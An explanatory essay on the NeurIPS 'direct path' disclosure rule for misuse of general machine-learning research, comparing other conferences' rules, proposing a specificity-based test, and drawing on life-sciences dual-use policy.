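# Which Misuses of General Machine-Learning Research Authors Should Disclose, and Which Enabling Effects They Can Leave Out

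## The disclosure rule, its origin and its wording

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. Its researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences, while researchers in many other sciences use journals. Since 2020, the organisers of several of these conferences have asked authors to discuss how their work could do harm. This is fairly easy for an author who builds a system for recognising faces in a crowd, but harder for one who has found a better way to train neural networks in general, because people could use that for almost anything.

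The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, addresses this difficulty in a few sentences of a form that every author fills in. Authors should point out a "direct path" from their result to a harmful application, but they need not mention that a general method makes harmful work easier along with all other work.

### How a machine-learning paper gets published

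Researchers write up a result in eight or nine pages and upload it by a fixed deadline. The organisers send it to reviewers, other researchers who often have their own papers in the same round. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, aims for three reviews per paper. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The authors reply to the reviews, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of submissions, recommends a decision. The program chairs run the whole process and write most of its rules. If the paper is accepted, the authors prepare a final version for the published proceedings.

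Conferences review many papers quickly. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) took submissions for its 2027 meeting until 16 September 2026, and scheduled reviews for 29 October and decisions for 9 December. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) received 16,092 submissions in 2026 and accepted 4,089, according to Robotics & Automation News' *CVPR 2026 fields 16000 paper submissions on technical advances in AI* (2026). Reviewers have little time to consider any one paper's effects on society, and usually have no training in judging them.

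Timing also limits what a rule about harm can do. By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have finished the research and may already have posted it as a preprint. Disclosure here means mentioning a possible harmful consequence in the paper, not withholding the work.

### General methods, dual use and deepfakes

General machine-learning research is work on methods, theory or models that is not tied to one application. Optimisers are the standard example. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers train it by running it on examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and changing the parameters slightly to reduce the error, often repeating this millions of times. The optimiser is the algorithm that calculates each change. A better optimiser reaches the same quality in fewer steps, whether the network is being trained to read X-rays or imitate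 voices.

A generative model produces new images, text, sound or other data resembling the data it learned from. A person can use one to make a deepfake, which is realistic synthetic media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. The maker often starts with an existing model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can adapt a general image generator to one person's face.

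A result is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Nearly everything in machine learning is dual-use, so authors cannot decide what to disclose from that label alone. Much of the help that general research gives to harmful uses is a generic enabling effect, meaning that the research helps them only because it helps nearly all uses of machine learning. A faster optimiser, for example, helps people who make deepfakes in the same way that it helps radiologists. The NeurIPS rule is meant to separate these effects from the ones that authors should mention.

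### Item 10 of the 2026 checklist

The NeurIPS paper checklist consists of questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact that authors have had to answer since 2021. The 2026 version has sixteen items. Authors answer each with yes, no or "N/A", and the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing.

Item 10, "Broader impacts", concerns effects on society. NeurIPS's examples of negative effects include malicious or unintended uses (such as disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance), unfair treatment of particular groups, and privacy and security problems. The organisers then say they expect many papers to be foundational research not tied to particular applications, before stating the direct-path rule.

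NeurIPS had two versions of the item for the 2026 conference, and they differ in important ways. One is in the paper template, the file in which authors write their submission, where NeurIPS has them keep the guidelines under each answer. The other is on the checklist guidelines web page, where NeurIPS addresses the author as "you".

| Point | Paper template | Guidelines page |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the paper discuss both positive and negative societal impacts? | Did the authors discuss negative impacts, "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper? |
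| Condition | "if there is a direct path to any negative applications" | "if you see a direct path to any negative applications" |
| Rule | "the authors should point it out" | "you should point it out" |
| Better generative models, usable for deepfakes and disinformation | "it is legitimate to point out" | "you might point out" |
| Generic optimiser, which could speed up the training of deepfake models | "it is not needed to point out" | "you do not need to mention" |
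| Short justification of the answer | Required, even for "N/A" | Optional |

Under the rule, authors have a mild duty: they "should" point out a direct path. The example that follows is weaker, because it treats disclosure as acceptable rather than required. On the guidelines page the author "might" mention deepfakes, and in the template it is "legitimate" to do so. If both sentences are taken literally, an author who improves a generative model without mentioning deepfakes breaks the rule, even though the example makes mentioning them optional.

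The example is better read as expecting this disclosure than as making it optional. NeurIPS contrasts the optimiser with the generative model, using "On the other hand", and says that the optimiser's author does not need to mention deepfakes. If the generative model's author did not need to mention them either, there would be no contrast. "Legitimate" does fit the optional reading, since it could reassure authors who worry that reviewers will find a remark about deepfakes speculative or hold it against them. "Might" may only mean that deepfakes for disinformation are one misuse the author could name, since a better image generator can also be used for fraud and harassment.

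So the example more plausibly illustrates a duty, but the text does not require that reading, and a reviewer who relies on it should expect some authors to disagree in good faith. The disagreement matters less because NeurIPS also tells authors that "no" is an acceptable answer with a proper justification and is generally not grounds for rejection. The duty reading is mainly useful to a reviewer as a fair basis for asking the authors to add something.

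In the template, the duty to disclose also applies whenever a direct path to misuse exists, while on the guidelines page it applies only if the author sees one. An author who honestly overlooked an obvious misuse has complied with the guidelines page but not with the template. Reviewers probably see the template's stricter wording, because its guidelines stay in the submitted PDF.

NeurIPS does not define "direct path" in either place, so its meaning has to be inferred from the two examples. Because both involve the same harm, its gravity cannot distinguish them. They differ in two respects: the generative-model result improves the output of one kind of network, while the optimiser speeds up the training of every kind. The examples do not show which difference matters, so it is unclear whether a technique that speeds up training only for image generators has a direct path to the harm.

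In the template, "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact, which is hardly true of a good optimiser. An author who discusses no impacts because the only harm they see is a generic enabling effect would answer more accurately with "no" and a sentence of explanation. The optimiser example also concerns only misuse. It does not excuse authors from considering the other harms NeurIPS asks about, which come from a technology that works as intended or from one that gives incorrect results.

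The mitigation strategies that authors "could" discuss include gated release of models (controlling who gets access), monitoring for misuse and, oddly, improving the efficiency and accessibility of machine learning. A few lines earlier, greater efficiency helped people make deepfakes. More efficient methods presumably count as mitigation because they spread the benefits more widely, but an author could then cite a faster optimiser as both a mitigation and an enabling effect under the same item.

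In item 11, NeurIPS separately asks what safeguards accompany the release of models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models and image generators. An author may have to disclose a possible misuse under item 10 even when releasing nothing that needs a safeguard.

### From the 2018 proposal to the 2021 checklist

The idea of using peer review for this purpose comes from *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which twelve computer scientists first posted in 2018 on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy. They complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the damage, like medical researchers who write about a treatment and ignore its side effects. They wanted reviewers to require papers to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".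 Papers that advance generative models, for instance, would have to discuss possible harm to democratic discourse and to privacy.

The rule therefore depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted. Hecht and colleagues suggested a generous starting threshold, under which authors should address any negative impact that is relevant to the paper and has had significant media coverage. Deepfakes easily meet that threshold for a paper on generative models. For a paper on optimisers there is no clear answer, because it depends on what counts as relevant and the proposal has no separate rule for general methods. NeurIPS later tried to solve this problem.

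In the proposal, Hecht and colleagues answer the objection that nobody can predict all the uses of a technology. They reply that researchers already make such predictions when they justify their work by the good it will do, so they should predict the harms too. They add that many harmful uses are foreseeable, and give the effect of self-driving vehicles on jobs as one that was obvious years ahead. This is a good reply to an author who promises social benefits in the introduction but claims to be unable to predict harms. It has less force against someone whose optimiser paper promises only faster training. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in standard statements, which they discouraged but considered better than silence.

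In February 2020, NeurIPS made it compulsory for every submission to include an impact statement, which describes the work's potential broader impact, both positive and negative. Ofer (2020), in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, reproduced the wording of the rule on the forum LessWrong. The organisers also reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality, for example where the work had "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

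The exemption for general research appeared in the accompanying list of questions and answers, where NeurIPS (2020) told authors that they could call the discussion not applicable if their work was very theoretical or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". It also supplied a sentence for theoretical papers, to the effect that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence, and referred authors to Hecht and colleagues for further guidance. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), authors opted out in about a tenth of all papers and in about a quarter of those in theory and in optimisation.

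The 2020 exemption depended on whether authors foresaw a particular application. It could have covered a paper on a general image generator, since its authors had no single use in mind. The present direct-path rule does not exempt such a paper, because it depends on how directly the result leads to a harmful use, and a general-purpose model can still lead directly to deepfakes.

Researchers were divided over the requirement. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto predicted that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues". In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that risk and the risk of uninformative or overly speculative statements. They also saw benefits, because technical researchers know their own methods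 best and can spot some applications and failures before anyone else, which gives policymakers more time.

Prunkl and colleagues found little encouragement in older schemes. University review boards mostly examine direct effects on study participants, which are narrower and better defined than the later uses of a result, yet different boards still reach very different judgments. They also describe an experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects in a grant application. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. The applicants said afterwards that they had lacked guidance on how to assess impacts.

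The NeurIPS 2021 program chairs replaced the stand-alone impact statement with a checklist. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that they read feedback from a survey of authors, followed a workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the conference. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how to write about it. Authors could put the discussion of impacts wherever it fitted best, and the questions were in the paper template so that authors would see them while writing rather than just before the deadline. The chairs wanted to keep the burden minimal, and let authors mark a question that did not apply "without much additional work".

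In that first version, NeurIPS asked only about "potential negative societal impacts". The guidelines page still has that question, but the template now covers positive impacts too. The passage on foundational research probably also dates from 2021, because another venue's checklist, largely copied from that year's NeurIPS version, has the same sentence.

In that announcement, the program chairs explained why they had a checklist but not why they drew the line at a direct path. The same year, a separate committee wrote in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) that authors should comment on "foreseeable applications of their work". That phrase is broader than "direct path", and NeurIPS has kept both in some form ever since.

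### The rules at other venues

The editors of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), who adapted their guidelines from those of NeurIPS, give the best explanation of why general methods are a special case. They call the difficulty "indirectness". Most papers present general-purpose methods, such as optimisation algorithms, while ethical concerns are easier to see in deployed applications, such as surveillance systems. Effects on the world also often come from the cumulative progress of many papers, so they are hard to attribute to any single one.

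Only the first of these two arguments is about distance from the harm. The second would also hold for a paper close to it. If image generators became convincing through a hundred small improvements, no single author made deepfakes possible, yet under the NeurIPS example each would have that misuse to point out. TMLR does not exempt papers on either ground. It expects a discussion of negative impacts "when applicable", asks authors to avoid "excessive speculation", and says that it will judge submissions partly by the depth of their ethical reflection.

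TMLR also shows that a method can be harmful without any particular application. Its example is a new adversarial attack, a technique for feeding a model inputs that make it fail, which could give malicious people an advantage. The editors expect defences or other mitigations for such an attack, as is usual in computer security, so calling the work only a method would be a weak excuse for omitting them.

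ICML's rule is the closest to the NeurIPS rule. In *Research Ethics*, its page of standards for authors, ICML says they should make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, application or data, and should discuss them. In 2024 ICML asked for this "whenever there are risks associated" with the work, so the addition of "directly" narrowed the duty. ICML adds that some risks may fall outside a paper's reasonable scope, particularly those from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways", and that authors need not address these "comprehensively".

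Read literally, this excuses less than NeurIPS does. NeurIPS has already predicted in print that somebody will use a faster optimiser to train deepfake models, so that use is neither unforeseeable nor speculative. The ICML call for papers gives the optimiser's author a better excuse. It requires an impact statement but offers a ready-made one, which says that the work has many potential consequences and that none needs highlighting. Authors may use it where the expected consequences are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". A generic enabling effect fits that description. But deepfakes from better image generators arguably fit it too, since everybody in the field knows about them, so ICML gives authors an excuse that the NeurIPS example does not.

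Language technology researchers submit their papers through ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* borrows heavily from the 2021 NeurIPS version. The checklist's makers kept the sentence on foundational research but changed what follows. They "encourage" authors who see "a path" to positive or negative applications to discuss risks. They dropped the word "direct" and the optimiser example, so the request covers more papers, but it is also softer. In the guidance under the question, ACL Rolling Review also tells authors to consider dual use, a term it applies to faulty results as well as misuse.

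CVPR invites authors to think about negative impacts and asks them to discuss any that are significant "or can be perceived that way by reviewers". It repeats the TMLR passage on indirectness almost word for word, with object recognition in place of optimisation, and then advises authors to "err on the side of transparency". Authors therefore have to guess what a reviewer will find worrying, which is easy for a paper on image quality.

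ICLR leaves most of the decision to the author. It recommends but does not require an ethics statement, which can cover "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", among other topics. Authors who know of no ethical issue in their paper can leave the statement out. In its Code of Ethics, ICLR expects contributors to discuss wider impacts "whenever necessary" and describes the code as a set of principles rather than prescriptions. ICLR has no direct-path test and no exemption for general methods, and it hardly needs one because the duty is so loose.

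An author who resubmits a rejected paper to another of these venues may therefore have to rethink the disclosure even though the research has not changed. The optimiser's author can omit the disclosure at NeurIPS and ICLR but must include at least a stock sentence at ICML.

### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

The direct-path rule in the NeurIPS checklist conflicts with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. In item 9, just above that rule, NeurIPS asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the code. In the code, which is part of the handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to communicate transparently "the known or anticipated consequences of research" and mentions no exemption for general methods.

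Suppose a researcher with a new optimiser reads both item 10 and the code. Item 10 does not require the researcher to mention deepfakes, but the code requires researchers to communicate known consequences, and this researcher knows about deepfakes from reading item 10. The code's clause on deception increases the conflict. Researchers "should communicate about whether their approach could be used" for harmful deception such as fraud or harassment, and whether people could use it to impersonate public figures and influence politics. A truthful researcher would have to say that the optimiser could be used in these ways, though only indirectly.

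The most sensible solution is to let the checklist, which is more specific, govern the code. NeurIPS supports this by saying that the points in the code inform the checklist, and that the checklist "outlines more concrete communication requirements". The code also names the checklist as one place where authors can communicate consequences. For several areas, including safety and discrimination, the code only tells researchers to "consider" the matter, which they can do without writing anything down. A strictly literal reading would require every optimiser paper to list fraud, impersonation, hate speech and every other misuse of neural networks. The list would be the same in each paper, so readers would learn nothing from it about any particular one.

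Even so, NeurIPS does not say which text prevails, and the code carries the heavier penalties. Violating it can lead to rejection or to the loss of a paper's published status, whereas answering "no" under item 10 generally carries no penalty. The difference in wording is unlikely to matter for a plain optimiser paper, which matches one of the examples. It matters more for papers that fall between the two examples, because the code's "could be used" covers much more than item 10's "direct path". For those papers, a reviewer can cite the code to ask for more disclosure, and an author can cite item 10 to justify less.

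### What disclosure costs an author

The rule's visible drawback is that disclosure takes up space. In 2020 the impact statement did not count toward the eight-page limit. When the checklist replaced it, the discussion did count, so Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the limit to nine pages and encouraged authors to use the extra room for societal impacts. Authors are not required to do so, and an author with one more experiment to report has a strong reason to use the page for that instead.

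The arrangement still holds in 2026. The NeurIPS handbook requires no section titled "broader impacts", and authors may put the discussion in the introduction, the conclusion or, "if appropriate", the supplementary material, as long as the paper stays within its page limit. The checklist and technical appendices do not count toward that limit. A short disclosure, such as two sentences on deepfakes, takes only a few lines out of nine pages. Arguing the point properly in the main text, where reviewers are sure to read it, takes more space. ICML and ICLR exclude their statements from the page limit, though ICLR caps its statement at one page.

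Authors may worry that disclosing a misuse gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors, not punish them, for being "up front" about limitations and potential negative impact. In the template, the assurance that reviewers will not penalise honesty appears under item 2, on limitations, but not under item 10, so an author who reads only the template could miss that honesty about misuse is also protected.

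Disclosing nothing can also have consequences for authors. Reviewers see the checklist answers, and so do ethics reviewers, who give an extra review to submissions flagged for ethical concerns. NeurIPS publishes the final answers with the paper. ICML warns authors who are considering its ready-made sentence that the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review".

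## How to test whether a result has a direct path to harm

NeurIPS gives authors two examples, a better image generator and a generic optimiser, but no test for other cases. If a paper resembles neither, its author and reviewer have to guess which one it is closer to. The six-step procedure below is a reconstruction that treats the two examples as settled and takes its criteria from the rules of other venues and the older debate over dual-use research in biology. NeurIPS has not adopted the procedure, so reviewers can use it to explain a judgment but cannot require authors to follow it.

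1. State the contribution as a change in what someone can do.
2. Name a misuse, a misuser and a victim.
3. List what the misuser still has to supply: data, skill, money or a further invention.
4. Estimate specificity, which is how much more the result helps this misuse than it helps machine-learning uses in general.
5. Estimate the added contribution, which is what the result makes possible for the misuser beyond the tools already available.
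6. Check whether a well-informed author could foresee the misuse without speculating.

At every step, the worse the harm, the weaker the evidence an author should need to mention it. The procedure covers only misuse, and authors also have to consider other harms.

### Describing the result and its misuse

An author can trace a misuse from a statement of what the result lets someone do, such as "A person with one graphics card can make a ten-second clip of a face that most viewers take for real." Authors usually describe a contribution as a technique (a new loss function) or a benchmark score, which doesn't show what anyone can now do. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, found that papers are often unclear on this point. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) asks authors to say whether they offer an incremental improvement or an entirely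 new technique, because a larger contribution brings a larger responsibility to consider the effects.

Stating what a method can do also keeps the assessment of harm from depending on which application the paper demonstrates. TMLR advises authors to replace a potentially harmful application when it is incidental to the paper, and gives the extreme example of replacing ethnicity classification with bird classification. But it still wants them to note the potential misuses. A method that can tell similar faces apart keeps that capability even if the paper tests it only on birds.

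A description of a misuse should identify the misuser, because dual-use problems come from what other people do. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, note that the same research can have bad as well as good uses, which is true of nearly all machine learning. More usefully, in a passage quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, they say that researchers face the dilemma "because of the potential actions of others", such as people who steal a dangerous agent or build on the published work. An author who cannot say who those others are has not yet described a misuse. "Bad actors could abuse this" is too vague to assess, but a reader can check a claim like "A swindler clones a chief executive's voice to order a bank transfer". Naming the victim also gives a first idea of how severe the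 harm is.

The next step is to list what the misuser still lacks. Photographs of a victim are easy to find, and a person can rent computing power. Skill is harder to get, though other people's software can replace much of it. A further invention is the biggest obstacle, because nobody can buy what does not exist yet. The experiments section of a good paper already contains some of this information. Partnership on AI recommends reporting the computing power used, partly because it indicates what others would need to train a similar model.

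### Specificity

Specificity can be written as a ratio. Let $g_h$ be the gain that a result brings to a harmful use, and $\bar{g}$ its average gain across all uses of machine learning. Then

$$S = \frac{g_h}{\bar{g}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that machine learning has a hundred equally common uses, including making deepfakes. An optimiser that makes training 30% faster speeds up all of them, so the average gain is 30%. Its specificity, which is the gain for deepfakes divided by the average gain, is 1. A better image generator improves results by 30% in five uses, including deepfakes, and does nothing for the other 95, so the average gain is 1.5% and the specificity is 20.

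The average has to cover all of machine learning. If it covered only uses of image generators, the better generator would also score about 1 and its paper would have nothing to disclose, which contradicts the NeurIPS example.

The ratio is imprecise because nobody can list all the uses of machine learning, gains in realism and speed are measured in different units, and the result depends on how finely one divides the uses. It can only show whether the value is about one or far above one, but that is usually enough to decide whether to write two sentences about deepfakes.

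A high ratio does not mean that a result does more harm than good. The generator in the example also has a ratio of 20 for film effects.

Specificity matters for two reasons. Readers learn nothing about a particular paper from a remark that is true of every paper. Specific results can also shift the balance between harmful and harmless uses, while generic results help both and leave the balance roughly unchanged. The philosopher Thomas Douglas makes a similar comparison in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). He argues that knowledge from nuclear physics or synthetic biology is more likely to serve terrorists when there is a clear mechanism for turning it into a weapon and evidence that some group wants to do so than when no such mechanism and motive are known.

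Generic results can still increase total harm by making every use easier, even if the balance between beneficial and harmful uses stays the same. The NeurIPS rule does not require papers to discuss that harm.

### Added contribution

Authors can estimate a paper's added contribution by comparing what a misuser could do the day before publication with what the same person can do the day after. The baseline is the best tool the misuser can already get, which may be a free app that no paper mentions. For specificity, the baseline is instead the method the paper improves on, often an older research model.

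Partnership on AI supports this criterion for a practical reason. If everyone who makes facial recognition more accurate writes about the shared risk of questionable surveillance, their statements become generic and superficial. It therefore recommends that authors reflect on the "marginal capability increase" from their own paper and cite other work for the rest.

Researchers sometimes take the idea much further and say that their choices make no difference, because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Douglas offers three replies:

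- Individuals sometimes do affect the pace. In January 2012 the scientists who had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets agreed, with others, to a 60-day halt. It lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it.
- Small delays may add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones.
- A person may have reason not to join a group that together does wrong, even if that person's own share is tiny, as many people believe about their carbon emissions.

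The argument that somebody else would do it anyway is even weaker as a reason not to disclose a misuse, because it is about whether withholding work achieves anything, and authors who disclose withhold nothing. The sensible baseline is therefore the tools that exist now, not those a rival laboratory may release soon.

### Foreseeable misuse

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics asks contributors to consider "foreseeable situations" in which people could use their technology to harm others, including by misuse. TMLR warns against "excessive speculation". Neither specifies where foresight ends and speculation begins, but Douglas's two ingredients make a reasonable test. The author should be able to point to a known mechanism and to evidence that somebody wants the result. Deepfakes have both, while a warning in an image-generation paper that faked satellite pictures could start a war would have the mechanism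 but need some evidence of the motive.

Douglas separates two versions of the objection that prediction is hopeless. The weapons example refutes the first, that guesses about use never have any predictive value. The second, that good guesses take more effort than they are worth, has more force, especially for individual scientists, who could lose a lot of research time. Douglas answers that an assessment can rest on simple rules of thumb, or even on intuition. He also suggests an agency that scientists could consult about likely uses, which would leave them mainly to predict what knowledge their work will produce. Machine-learning authors have no such agency, but predicting what knowledge their work will produce is close to the first step of the procedure.

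### The two NeurIPS examples

The table applies all six steps to the two examples. The propagandist is an invented detail.

| Step | Better image generator | Generic optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change in what someone can do | Make more convincing pictures | Train any network faster |
| 2. Misuse, misuser, victim | A propagandist fakes a photograph of a candidate | The same |
| 3. What is still missing | Photographs of the candidate, some computing power, modest skill | A generative model and everything in the other column, or almost nothing if the propagandist already trains such models |
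| 4. Specificity | Far above 1 | About 1 |
| 5. Added contribution | Depends on the tools already available | Depends on the size of the speed-up |
| 6. Foreseeable? | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Disclose | Can leave out |

Specificity is the only criterion that cleanly separates the two examples. An author can foresee the misuse of either paper and describe it equally concretely. What a propagandist would still need depends on which propagandist one imagines, and either paper could contribute more to the misuse. A reviewer who asks only whether somebody could misuse the work would therefore get the same answer for both papers, and would ask optimiser authors for a disclosure that NeurIPS does not require.

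It is fair to be suspicious of the specificity test, because it was built from the two cases it fits, and other tests fit them too. For example, a rule could say that a result has a direct path to harm if it improves output, but not if it only speeds up training. That rule has no obvious reason behind it, and it would excuse a technique that made voice cloning, and nothing else, a thousand times cheaper. Under the specificity test, that technique has a direct path. The NeurIPS wording doesn't confirm the specificity reading, though, and an author could reasonably dispute it.

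### Why counting steps fails

The number of steps between a paper and a harm depends on how the path is described, so counting them isn't a reliable test of whether the path is direct. To misuse the image generator, the propagandist has to get the code, collect training images, rent computers, train the model, fine-tune it on photographs of the candidate, generate pictures, choose the best one and post it. An author who would rather not disclose this misuse can list all eight steps, while a worried reviewer can describe the same path in two, as running the model and posting the picture.

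Counting the steps between a result and a harm can give the wrong answer even when the count is accurate. Someone who already trains deepfake models can often adopt a new optimiser in two steps, by changing a line or two of the training program and running it again. By this measure, the optimiser is closer to the harm than the image generator is.

Specificity has a similar weakness, because it can depend on how finely one divides the uses. But if a result helps every use equally, the ratio is 1 however one divides them, so the exemption for truly generic methods does not depend on who assesses them.

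The list of missing items is still worth making if the author judges how hard each item is to supply instead of just counting them, because one unsolved research problem is a greater obstacle than ten routine downloads.

### When the criteria conflict

A new face-swapping method might clearly beat earlier research methods but work only as well as an existing free app. Its specificity is high, but it adds almost nothing to what people can already do. One could argue that the authors have nothing to disclose, because no victim is worse off.

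Authors should briefly disclose a direct path to harm even when an equally good tool is already available. NeurIPS asks whether a direct path exists, and the existence of another path doesn't change that. The claim that an equally good tool is available is also hard for a reviewer to verify and can be out of date within months. Exempting every small advance would ignore the cumulative progress that TMLR describes. For an incremental advance, Partnership on AI thinks a short statement that cites a fuller discussion may be sufficient. So how much a paper adds to existing tools should mostly determine how much its author writes about the misuse, while how specific and foreseeable the misuse is should determine whether the author has to write anything.

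The opposite conflict is harder. Suppose an optimiser cuts the cost of all training a hundredfold. Its specificity is still 1, yet people who could never have afforded to train a deepfake model now can. The procedure exempts the author from disclosing this, and so does NeurIPS, whose example sets no limit on the speed-up. Somebody who cares only about total harm will think the exemption is a mistake. Douglas's reply about joining a group that together does wrong also supports disclosure, since everyone who makes training cheaper belongs to the group that makes deepfakes cheaper. But that reply alone would require a disclosure in nearly every optimiser paper, and Douglas uses it to argue that scientists should think about uses, which does not require a written statement each time. The direct-path rule does not require the author to discuss what much cheaper training would do to the world,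 though the author may well want to.

A result can also turn out to be highly specific to a misuse that nobody foresaw. Its authors have broken no duty by not disclosing that misuse, but once a reviewer points it out, it is foreseeable, and the authors can add it to the final version.

### How far severity lowers the bar

The standard example of severe misuse comes from biology. In 2001, according to *Dual-use decision making*, Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed every mouse without genetic resistance, vaccinated or not, and 60% of those with it. The work might have helped control rodent plagues. But poxviruses are genetically similar, so somebody might also use the research to modify one that spreads between people, such as smallpox.

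This case looks weaker than deepfakes on the third step. The misuser needs a human poxvirus, a laboratory, considerable skill and some luck, because a change that works in mice may not work in people. A propagandist with an image generator needs far less. But it would be odd to mention the deepfake and leave out the possible pandemic, because a harm this large is worth a sentence even if the chance of it is small.

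For the same reason, the author can apply the other steps less strictly when the harm is very severe, accepting a vaguer description of the misuser, a specificity of three instead of twenty, a smaller added contribution and weaker evidence of motive.

Severity should lower the specificity that an author needs to find before disclosing, but it should always stay above 1. If a harm is severe enough, almost any probability of it gives a large expected harm. Without that lower limit, every optimiser paper would have to mention that somebody might train a model that helps to design a virus, and the exemption for general methods would disappear.

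### The misuser's free choice

An author might accept all of this and still object that the blame for a deepfake lies with the person who freely chose to make it, not with the researcher who published the method.

Douglas discusses this defence as part of what he calls scientific isolationism, the view that scientists may decide what to research or publish without morally appraising its likely uses. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin came close to this view when he attributed the misuse of knowledge to "politicians, engineers and technologists". Douglas compares scientists with arms manufacturers, who also say that they neither intend nor directly cause the misuse of their products. Most people find that defence unpersuasive. They would likewise expect a firm whose household chemicals are useful for making illegal drugs to at least consider who is buying them. Douglas grants that scientists'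 obligation may be somewhat weaker when they neither intend the misuse nor are directly responsible for it, but he does not think the obligation disappears in every case.

The analogy is imperfect because a chemical firm can turn away a suspicious customer, while authors can't choose who uses a public paper. This weakens the case for expecting authors to control who uses their work, but not the case for expecting them to say what the work could do, which is one of the few precautions a paper itself can contain.

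A wrongdoer's free choice cannot explain why NeurIPS treats the optimiser and the image generator differently. Someone must choose to make the deepfake in both examples, so if that choice relieved researchers of any need to mention misuse, it would do so in both.

The strength of the defence that someone else would cause the harm depends partly on what researchers are being asked to do. Much of the biological literature concerns heavy duties, and *The dual use of research ethics committees* mentions stopping research, informing public authorities and not publishing. A scientist could reasonably refuse to abandon a project over what a stranger might do with it, but the same defence is less convincing as a reason not to write a two-sentence disclosure.

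Douglas thinks the best argument for not asking authors to consider misuse is a division of moral labour. Lawyers argue for their own clients and rely on the legal system to produce fair verdicts overall. Scientists could likewise pursue knowledge and let expert bodies assess its uses, which would avoid duplicated work and leave the assessment to people trained for it. But this only works if the expert bodies assess misuse, and Douglas found that in many fields they did not. Ethics committees generally had no instructions to consider it, and most funders did not consider it either. NeurIPS has ethics reviewers, but they see only flagged papers, so somebody has to notice the problem first, and the author is well placed to do so.

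### The "directly misapplied" standard in the life sciences

For years, US policy on biological research used a phrase very close to "direct path". The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, faced the same difficulty as the machine-learning conferences, because almost any result in the field could help someone do harm. In a 2007 report, it proposed criteria for a narrower category, dual use research of concern. A working group's draft of the criteria, published by NSABB, describes this as research that could be "directly misapplied with sufficient scope" to threaten national security. The draft calls for scientific expertise and sound judgment about the "probability or foreseeability" of misuse.

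The government kept the phrase in its 2012 policy. Patterson (2012) told an association of research universities that most life-sciences research could conceivably count as dual-use, and that the goal was to find the subset most readily misused. The definition covered research that one can reasonably expect, "based on current understanding", to yield something people could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

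The biological definition includes two of the six steps. Its requirement of reasonable anticipation covers foreseeability, and the word "directly" concerns what the misuser still has to supply. The definition also sets a threshold for severity with the words "significant threat", so a harm to one person would not count, while NeurIPS refers to "any negative applications". Specificity is missing, probably because the older policies relied on lists, and research on a listed pathogen is already much closer to biological harm than research in general. Machine learning has no comparable list, so its authors have to estimate specificity themselves.

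The US government's 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens that could cause pandemics described the concern as research that people could misapply with little or no modification. This is a helpful way to understand a "direct" path to harm. A machine-learning author can likewise ask how much someone would have to change a released model to misuse it.

An executive order of May 2025 called for that policy to be replaced. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices that the agency issued in the following weeks, one of them on terminating or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function research". On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the successor, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight rules of 2012 and 2014. The new policy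 does not contain the words "directly misapplied". Authors can still borrow the phrase as an analogy, but they should not cite it as the current US standard.

The new U.S. Government definition of dangerous work on biological agents depends on outcomes. Work qualifies if it aims at, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, and if society could suffer seriously as a consequence. These results include making the agent more transmissible and altering which hosts it infects. Nobody has to misuse the work, so an accidental leak counts as much as an attack. This avoids the argument about free choice, but it works only because biologists can list in advance the changes that make a pathogen more dangerous.

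Machine-learning reviewers could use the U.S. Government policy's definition of an experiment's potential for an outcome, which depends on whether people with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Results that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. For misuse, this would be a fairer test of foreseeability than whether a particular author happened to think of it.

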